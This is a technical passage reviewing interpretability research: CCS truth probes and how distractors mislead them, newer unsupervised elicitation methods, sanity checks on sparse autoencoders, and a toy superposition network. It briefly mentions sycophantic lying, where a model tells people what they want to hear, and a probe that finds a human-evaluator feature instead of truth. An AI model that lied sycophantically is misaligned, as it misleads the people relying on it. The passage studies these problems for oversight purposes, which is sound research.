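| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 7 a prime number? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is ice hotter than steam? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This probe gets half the questions right, which is no better than guessing, yet its loss is lower than the 0.05 in the earlier example. There are 16 ways to label four questions yes or no, and for each of them some probe has zero loss.

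A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that covers intermediate values. For any probe and any labelling of the questions, another probe exists that has the same loss and answers according to the labelling. They construct it by replacing both outputs with 1 minus their value wherever the original probe disagrees with the labelling. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term is still 0.01.

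The original confidence term would change from 0.04 to 0.01, because only an output near 0 makes it low. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a corrected version that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike, min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻), 1 − *p*(*x*⁺), 1 − *p*(*x*⁻)}². This is 0.01 both before and after the change.

Farquhar and colleagues stress that the theorems prove only that these probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. For instance, a model's representation is unlikely to contain a direction that predicts coin tosses for new questions. Linear probes are less limited on the training questions. Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that a training set can easily have fewer examples than the representation has dimensions. A linear probe can then usually fit any labelling that includes both answers,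 which is why researchers use control tasks with arbitrary labels to check what a probe can fit.

The theorems don't establish which probe CCS finds, which depends on the inductive bias of training. CCS could still find truth if truth were the easiest feature to find.

### Film reviews with an added word

To see what training finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, and a set of film reviews. Both prompts in a contrast pair had the same review, followed by a claim that its sentiment was "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. They made a second version of the prompts by adding the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the rest. For each version, they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in the random seed.

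CCS identified the sentiment accurately without the added words. Adding them reduced its accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes then distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts in a "Banana" pair a probability of 1, and the consistency term would be 1. To get a low loss, a probe has to output 1 for "positive" with "Shed" and for "negative" with "Banana", and 0 for the other two combinations. A linear probe can do this only if the model represents the combination along its own direction. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) cites evidence that language models do represent such combinations.

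Normalisation doesn't remove this direction. If its value is +1 for "positive" with "Shed" and −1 for "positive" with "Banana", the average over all the "positive" texts is 0, so subtracting the average changes nothing.

Because real data rarely contain stray words like "banana", Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. Most of the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This doesn't prove that they had found a representation of Alice's beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

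In another experiment, the task was to identify a text's topic. The prompt explained that Alice disliked capitalism and always gave a wrong answer for companies, but Alice gave no opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and did well on the other topics.

The size of these effects varies between models. With a model trained to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect. Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's opinion had a weaker effect in the models they tested, and they couldn't reproduce the experiment about companies on any of three models. They did reproduce the failure with random words. On Mistral-7B, CCS was right about the sentiment 53% of the time. A probe trained on labels was right 94% of the time, so the model still represented the sentiment, but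 CCS had found something else.

### Why principal component analysis does nearly as well

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency term. They subtracted one representation in each pair from the other, applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences, and classified each question by which side of zero it fell on along the direction of highest variance. This was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA also picked out the added words, and that the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

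Laurito and colleagues explain the resemblance with a short calculation. Let *X* and *Y* be the positions of the two texts in a pair along some direction. Both average zero after normalisation, so the variance of their difference is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*]

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The last term adds to the variance when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents.

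The confidence term matters more than the consistency term. On the film reviews, with Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem's probes were 87% accurate with both terms, 81% with only the confidence term, and 60% with only the consistency term. Ruling out the 0.5 solution in other ways did not make up for the missing confidence term. The confidence term's main effect was to pull the probe towards directions with high variance. Without it, a probe can satisfy the consistency term with a direction along which the texts barely differ, so that every output is close to 0.5.

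Schouten and Bloem also found a case of distraction that nobody had planted. CCS did little better than chance on COPA, a dataset of questions about everyday causes and effects. They replaced the CCS loss with an equation that has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random seed. The equation ranks directions by how little the sum of the two representations in each pair varies, compared with the representations themselves. On COPA, the top direction separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones. For example, after a man cuts in line, it put "I confronted him" on one side and "I smiled at him" on the other. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

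The ranking can indicate, without any labels, when CCS may be unreliable. If one direction clearly stands out, the pairs probably differ in only one way. On the datasets where CCS was unreliable, the scores were more evenly spread. But the ranking can't identify which direction is truth, so Schouten and Bloem had to read the examples and check the labels.

### Repairing the normalisation

Laurito and colleagues' fix, cluster normalisation, groups similar pairs and subtracts a separate average within each group. In the earlier example, every "positive" text in the "Shed" group has the value +1 for the unwanted combination, so subtracting the group's average leaves 0. The direction for truth remains because "positive" is the right answer for about half the reviews in each group, so the average along that direction is already close to 0. To avoid grouping pairs by their correct answers, the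 method groups them by the average of each pair's two representations, which should be about the same whichever text is true.

The table shows the accuracy on sentiment with Mistral-7B.

| Method | Random words added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 68% |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| Probe trained on labels | 94% | 85% |

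Cluster normalisation removes distractions that both texts in a pair share, such as an added word. It probably wouldn't help with COPA, where the pleasant answer and the unpleasant one are in different texts of the same pair. Farquhar and colleagues had also raised the problem that CCS's results depend on the wording of the prompt, which shouldn't matter if CCS reads out what the model knows. Cluster normalisation made no difference to this. In Laurito and colleagues' tests on common misconceptions, CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 76% with one that introduced a careful professor who doesn't fall for myths. With cluster normalisation, the figures were 65% and 76%.

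Adding more logical conditions might rule out some of the wrong features. But Farquhar and colleagues expect a capable language model to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps it predict what they write, and such beliefs can be as logically consistent as the truth. They doubt Burns's argument that there would be few enough of these features for researchers to list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. One of the features might represent what a human evaluator would believe, and a probe that found it would act like the human simulator.

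### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods without labels can be much more accurate on standard tests. Internal coherence maximisation, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score

*U* = *αP* − *I*

where *P* measures how well the language model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts the contradictions between labels, and *α* sets the balance. Without *I*, giving every example the same label could score well. On a test of common misconceptions and a set of maths problems, models trained on the resulting labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones.

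This score also rewards any concept that the model can apply coherently, and it works best when the intended concept is already prominent. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, where they defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favors mentioning the sun.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA, a cheaper relative of Wen and colleagues' method and several others under less favourable conditions. They also included a probe trained on labelled easy questions, in the hope that it would work on hard ones. No method was reliable:

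- If the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the tense of one solution, which is probably less prominent to the model, usually made a difference of less than 2 points.
- When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.
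- In a test on computer commands, at least 99% of the training examples were safe. Most methods had at most a 75% chance of ranking a random safe example above a random malicious one, where guessing would give 50%. The probe trained on easy questions reached 87% with a large model, but only 67% with a smaller one.

Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the correct answers. They warn that these methods are meant for situations where nobody has the answers, so a failure could go unnoticed.

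Training a probe directly on labels avoids the problem in the two theorems, because a random labelling no longer has a low loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe has found truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at each layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, they labelled almost all true negated statements false and almost all false ones true. A probe that only detected whether the city and country match would make the same errors. It would label "The city of Paris is not in Australia" false because Paris and Australia don't match.

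From the middle layers on, the probes handled negation well, so the model seems to compute something closer to truth. A test on ordinary statements would not have distinguished the good probes from the bad ones. The probes also had more trouble detecting truth when checking a statement took several steps, such as counting the German cities in a list.

More varied training data helps with some of this. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that linear probes transfer well between most kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical, but fail on sycophantic lying, where a model tells people what they want to hear. A probe trained on all of these together did well on each, which suggests that a general direction exists even though narrower training misses it. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested truthfulness representations on increasingly unfamiliar inputs and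 concluded that they rely on superficial resemblance to familiar ones. Joint training also needs labelled examples of each kind of lie, which are hardest to get for questions that people can't check.

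## Sparse autoencoders that reconstruct well with the wrong features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions in a language model's representation at once, and researchers name them afterwards, whereas a truth probe is trained to find one direction that a researcher has named in advance. Researchers use SAEs to break a representation into parts that a person can understand, such as one part for legal terms and another for DNA sequences. But an SAE's loss measures only how closely the parts add up to the original representation and how few parts are used, and the wrong parts can score fairly well on both.

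### What a sparse autoencoder is for

The individual numbers in a language model's representation are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If only a few features are active at a time, the representation *x* of a word in its context is a sum

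*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ

where the *f*s are the directions of the features and the *a*s are their strengths, almost all of them zero. For the word "Paris", the active features might be "city", "France" and "capital letter".

An SAE tries to recover this sum. The encoder turns *x* into a long list of strengths *z*, and the decoder multiplies each strength by a direction of its own and adds up the results to get the reconstruction *x̂*. Each entry in the list is a latent, and the decoder's directions together form a dictionary. The list is much longer than *x*, often 16 to 64 times as long, so that there is room for every feature. The original loss is

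*L* = E[‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, as in the autoencoders for images. The second term adds up the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. *λ* sets the balance between the two terms.

Several newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so some inputs get more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs train a small dictionary inside a larger one.

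Researchers usually report the reconstruction error as explained variance:

1 − E‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / E‖*x* − E[*x*]‖²

This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average representation.

A latent can explain most of a feature without having the right direction. Suppose one feature is active with strength 1, and the nearest latent points 37 degrees away from it (a cosine of 0.8). A latent strength of 0.8 minimizes the squared error, leaving 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The latent has removed 64% of the error, and other latents can reduce the rest.

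### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial representations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each sample by adding about 20 of them, with strengths close to 1. They set the SAEs to match, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. For a dictionary of random directions, the best cosine similarity would usually be only about a third.

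When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders each explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features and Matryoshka recovered only one. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so it was possible to recover them.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is expected from the loss, because the most common feature contributes about 20,000 times as much to the average error as the rarest.

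The true directions with the true strengths would explain 100% of the variance with the same number of active latents, so these SAEs had not found an equally good alternative. They fell short partly because the encoder has to choose the latents in a single step. The 20 active features overlap by chance with every other direction. For an inactive feature, these overlaps typically add up to about 0.45 in size, compared with a signal of about 1 for an active one. With thousands of features, the encoder will often make mistakes. Korznikov and colleagues regard an explained variance of 71% as reasonably good, since SAEs on real models reach about 80%. A researcher who sees that score on a real model can't tell whether a better dictionary exists.

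The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real ones, so Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in which some features tend to occur together and some are special cases of others. The table shows the results for *k* = 100. The last column is the cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent, averaged over all features.

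| Design | Explained variance | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Here the designs with higher explained variance mostly had better features too. But explained variance is misleading as an absolute score, because 0.89 sounds close to perfect and went with a cosine of only about 0.5. With other designs, even the ranking can fail. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a type of encoder that reconstructs the benchmark's data well but scores poorly on its features. It lowers the error by exploiting the overlaps between the true directions.

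A dictionary with inaccurate directions may still contain much of the right structure. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) started a slower method, which alternates between improving the strengths and improving the directions, from the decoder of a trained TopK SAE. Its agreement score with the correct answer rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. When the method started from a random dictionary, the score began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

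### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

On real models, researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. To find out how much these measures depend on what an SAE has learned, Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of deliberately limited SAE:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can change during training, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
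- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google whose representations have 2,304 dimensions. Each SAE had 73,728 latents and trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Besides explained variance, Korznikov and colleagues used three measures:

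- For interpretability, a language model describes a latent after reading the passages that activate it most. Another copy of the model then uses the description to guess which of 100 other passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing would score 0.5.
- Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates, for example, positive reviews from negative ones, and measures how accurately a probe can classify reviews from that latent alone. Guessing again scores 0.5.
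- Causal editing copies some of the latent values for one word, such as "Tokyo", into the representation of another, such as "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The table shows results for BatchTopK with about 160 active latents. The interpretability column has only the two average scores that the paper's text gives for this design.

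| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In summarising these results, Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines match full training, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline, since the 0.69 is the frozen decoder's and the 0.73 is the soft-frozen decoder's. The 0.87 is probably also the soft-frozen decoder's, although the detailed results give that decoder 0.88. No single baseline did as well as the fully trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder was close on sparse probing but far behind on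 causal editing.

The frozen decoder's score of 0.55 on causal editing is barely better than making no edit. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact but would leave all the others alone. The frozen decoder was therefore further behind than it looks from the scores alone.

The same floor makes the results from other layers and models hard to interpret. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on causal editing and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. One of the frozen decoders on Llama explained none of the variance, and probing it was no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Similar scores at these layers mean only that none of the SAEs could edit facts well.

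Across all the models and layers, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between a fully trained SAE and a limited one, with three random seeds for each. The fully trained SAE did significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. It is therefore too strong to say that the limited SAEs match the fully trained ones, but some of the gaps are remarkably small for SAEs with random parts.

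### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The best baseline is also the least random. A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a typical absolute cosine of 0.02. Turning a latent 37 degrees towards a feature raises its cosine with that feature to about 0.6. Training can therefore align every latent substantially with whichever feature is most useful.

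With both the frozen and the soft-frozen decoder, the encoder still learns freely and determines when each latent is active. Interpretability and sparse probing scores depend on when latents are active, so they can be good even if the decoder directions aren't. The frozen encoder is the better control for these two measures. It scored 0.64 on sparse probing, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

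Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance of less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ that any latent in the soft-frozen decoder could reach a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature. This rules out close matches, but not the partial matches that a latent can reach by turning 37 degrees.

In a further experiment that supports their side of the argument, they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which lets a direction turn only 18 degrees and reach a cosine of only about 0.3 with a chosen feature. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64. An SAE can evidently do well on these measures with directions that are mostly random.

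Korznikov and colleagues suspected that ordinary SAEs also work this way because, in one training run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of the training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of the decoder's directions were still close to where they started. But directions can keep moving after the loss has nearly stopped falling. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) compares an SAE that has a free decoder with one that has a soft-frozen decoder. By the end of training, the free decoder's directions had a median cosine of only 0.23 with their starting points. The soft-frozen decoder's median was 0.80, the lowest value allowed, so its directions would probably have moved further if they could. The free decoder scored 1.19 times as high as the soft-frozen one on a measure of how much each latent affects the language model's output.

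### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Another way to test the measures is to randomise the language model and train the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of open language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Some of their random models had Pythia's weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. As a control, they gave a trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise each time a word was repeated.

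They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and tested how well the descriptions predicted which words activate each latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. On the smallest models, the trained version scored higher. Reconstruction scores were broadly similar for trained and random models.

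The representations in a language model with random weights still contain information about the text. The model represents a given word similarly each time, so an SAE can learn a latent that is active only on "serendipitous". Such a latent is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity well. Heap and colleagues tested for such latents by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, the latents mostly remained active on only one or a few words.

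A short calculation shows why random weights need not destroy the structure of the text. Suppose the input to a layer is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of strengths and the columns of *D* are the directions of the features. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

Multiplying by *W* changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so an SAE trained on *Wx* could still recover *z* correctly. The features it found would be real, but they would be features of the text, not anything the model had learned. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with nonlinear layers may also make data look sparser than it was. They don't know which effect matters more in a language model, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

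A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarised informal replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others, who accepted the result but thought that the method of writing and scoring the descriptions explained part of it. This fits the finding about single words, since a score that counts every easily described latent as a success can't distinguish latents for single words from latents for concepts.

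A test that requires more than recognising words does separate trained models from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a model of chess games. The model reads only the list of moves, so it has to work out where the pieces are. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best SAEs scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board from their latents. SAEs trained on a random model with the same architecture scored 0.01, because the text doesn't state where the pieces are and the random model therefore has no such information to preserve. Linear probes trained on the correct positions scored 0.98, so the SAEs still missed some of what the model represented.

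Even this test could be misleading. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the SAEs scored 0.52 because many pieces were still on their starting squares. Leaving out those squares reduced the score to 0.01.

Heap and colleagues point out that many concepts in language, such as rare words, come up only occasionally, which suits an SAE, whereas useful concepts in chess may come up often. The chess result shows that SAEs can recover something a model has learned, but not how often they do so in a language model.

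### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds the features a model uses, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them too. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). According to Noël, they found that SAEs differing only in the random seed shared about 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than the original design did, even though TopK recovered known features best in the artificial test.

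In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) examined how reproducibility depends on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired each SAE's latents one to one with the reference's, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent has an agreed counterpart if both pairings match it to the same latent, and a close match if both cosines are also at least 0.7. The table shows the results on Gemma-2-2B, where "ReLU" is the original design.

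| Training tokens | ReLU: agreed counterpart | ReLU: close match | BatchTopK: agreed counterpart | BatchTopK: close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Good reconstruction took far less data than the latents needed to settle. One ReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents scored 0.993 for preserving the language model's predictions after 5 million tokens, and 0.995 after 500 million. Judged by this score alone, training would have looked almost complete after 5 million tokens, when most of the latents were still far from their final directions.

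A latent and its agreed counterpart in the reference SAE often had different meanings. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, a latent responded to medical topics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. When the two latents had close directions, their meanings also agreed. For example, both SAEs had a latent for comparatives followed by "than".

This experiment did not test agreement between seeds. In two of the three examples that Ghosh and colleagues print, the paired latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, some of the agreement on counterparts may come from those shared weights, and SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less.

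Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will approach the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training comes close to the best possible loss and that every solution with the best loss has the same features. The second assumption is in doubt, so more data alone may not make the features agree.

Features that differ between runs may still contain the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur across seeds. For example, one SAE might have a latent for Monday and another for Tuesday, while a second SAE has one latent for both days and one for the difference between them. Both pairs span the same plane, so the difference between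 the SAEs matters only if a researcher wants to claim that the model has a feature for Monday.

Some reported disagreements between SAEs also come from how researchers measure them. Researchers often test whether a latent matters by switching it off at the token where it is most active and measuring how much the language model's output changes. But that token can differ between SAEs, even for similar latents. Noël compared two pairs of SAEs that Google had released for the same model, using latents with nearly the same direction in both SAEs of a pair. Only 43% of these latents in one pair, and 39% in the other, were most active at the same token in both SAEs.

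Noël then trained six SAEs from the same starting weights and measured the effects of their latents. Differences between SAEs in the effects of particular latents accounted for 7.6% of the variance in one language model and 11.9% in another. When Noël measured every SAE at the same tokens, the figures fell to about zero and 2.4%. The six SAEs had the same starting weights, so this result doesn't explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different features.

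### The case for sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues have narrowed their conclusion. In February 2026 they wrote that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that the usual measures can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and describes the work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs in general. The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because if a measure can't tell a good dictionary from a bad one, similar scores don't show that the fully trained dictionary is bad.

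Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* provides independent evidence that the measures are weak. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, by repeating the tests on the same SAE, comparing the scores with known features in artificial data, and checking whether the scores could distinguish different stages of training. Two of the tests did so badly that Chanin recommends not using them, and the rest were noisier than researchers had assumed. Improving one measure can also worsen another. When Ghosh and colleagues chose training examples that were as different from each other as possible, instead of at random, interpretability improved in 79% of comparisons while reconstruction generally got worse.

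More demanding tests may distinguish the dictionaries better. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with frozen random parts do worse than fully trained ones when a few edits to the latents must produce a specific change in how the model performs a task.

An SAE can also be useful without finding the only correct set of features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Marks and colleagues on how a small language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's behaviour on this task, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the explanation was incomplete because it included the SAE's reconstruction error as a component that nobody had interpreted. Removing that error from the model's main representations severely disrupted it.

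How much the missing features matter depends on what the SAE is used for. A latent that reliably detects medical topics, for example, can be useful as a detector even if another SAE would divide those topics differently. A claim that the model itself computes with a particular feature needs more evidence, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking that the feature reappears in other runs. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE should also train the three limited versions and report the gap on each measure separately.

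Some researchers have started to decompose a model's weights instead of its representations. Shi and colleagues describe a method by Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) that splits the weights into simple components, most of which the model doesn't need for any given input. On a language model with 67 million weights, the method used about 6,500 to 7,000 components whether the researchers allowed half or four times as many as in their main experiment. Transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, used more latents when given larger dictionaries. The stable component count suggests that the number depends more on the model than on the researcher's settings. However, when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful combinations of components to remove, they found that removing ones the method had marked as unimportant could still change the model's output drastically.

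## A toy network whose low loss came from an unplanned term in its labels

Researchers also study superposition in toy networks, where they choose the features themselves. One such network had such a low loss that its 50 neurons seemed to be computing 100 functions. A later analysis traced the low loss to a term in the labels that the designers hadn't planned.

### Storing features and computing with them

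In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore it. When five features were often active, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

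Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. The network recovers *f*₁ as ReLU(*h*) and *f*₂ as ReLU(−*h*), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This fails only when both features are active, because *h* is then 0 and both appear to be absent. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

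*Computation* in superposition is a stronger claim than storage. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes storing many features in a small space from computing with more features than there are neurons. Elhage and colleagues found a limited case of such computation, in which a trained network computed the absolute values of more inputs than it had neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes, for every pair in a long list of yes-or-no features, whether both are active. If the list is long enough and only a few features are active at once, the construction needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them.

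### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built their toy network to test a method for splitting a network's weights into simple components. It has 100 inputs, each of which is zero 99% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For each input *x*ᵢ, the network has to output

*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + ReLU(*x*ᵢ)

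It does this in three steps:

1. Each input has its own fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The network multiplies each direction by the value of its input and adds up the results.
2. A layer of 50 neurons, each of which applies a ReLU, reads this vector and adds its own output to it. The path that carries the original vector past the neurons is the residual connection.
3. To get output *i*, the network takes the dot product of the final vector with the direction of input *i*.

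The residual connection supplies *x*ᵢ, so the neurons only have to compute ReLU(*x*ᵢ) for each *i*. One neuron can compute one of these functions exactly, but there are twice as many functions as neurons.

The naive solution gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. Ignoring an input costs nothing when it is negative, because its ReLU is zero, and costs *x*² when it is positive. The average cost over the range from −1 to 1 is

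½ ∫₀¹ *x*² d*x* = 1/6

Since the network ignores half of the inputs, the average over all of them is 1/12, or 0.0833. (This is the loss per feature, which is the mean squared error divided by the probability that an input is active.)

The trained network did better, with a loss of about 0.06 according to a forum post by Jai, Sara and colleagues on their later reanalysis. Its weights also suggested that the neurons shared the computation. Braun and colleagues found that the network treated all 100 inputs about equally and that several neurons contributed to each function, although its outputs were too small, at about 1.6 instead of 2 for an input of 1.

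A loss below the naive one therefore looked like proof of computation in superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which reused the network as a test case, still attributed the better loss to several neurons working together on each function. Braun and colleagues more cautiously called what the network did "compressed computation", because they suspected that its solution depended less on how rarely the inputs were active than computation in superposition should.

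### The mixing matrix

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found the unplanned term by working out what the residual connection contributes. The dot product of two random directions in 1,000 dimensions is not exactly zero. It is typically about 0.03 in size, and it can be positive or negative. If *e*ᵢ is the direction of input *i*, the residual connection adds to output *i*

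*x*ᵢ + Σ (*e*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other inputs *j*. The target includes *x*ᵢ but not the sum, so the neurons have to cancel the sum as well as compute the ReLU. Their real task is to produce

ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ

with *M*ᵢⱼ = −*e*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ. Bhagat and colleagues call *M* the mixing matrix, because it mixes the other inputs into each label. They showed that the original network is equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons trained on these labels, which let them change *M* directly and see what happened to the loss.

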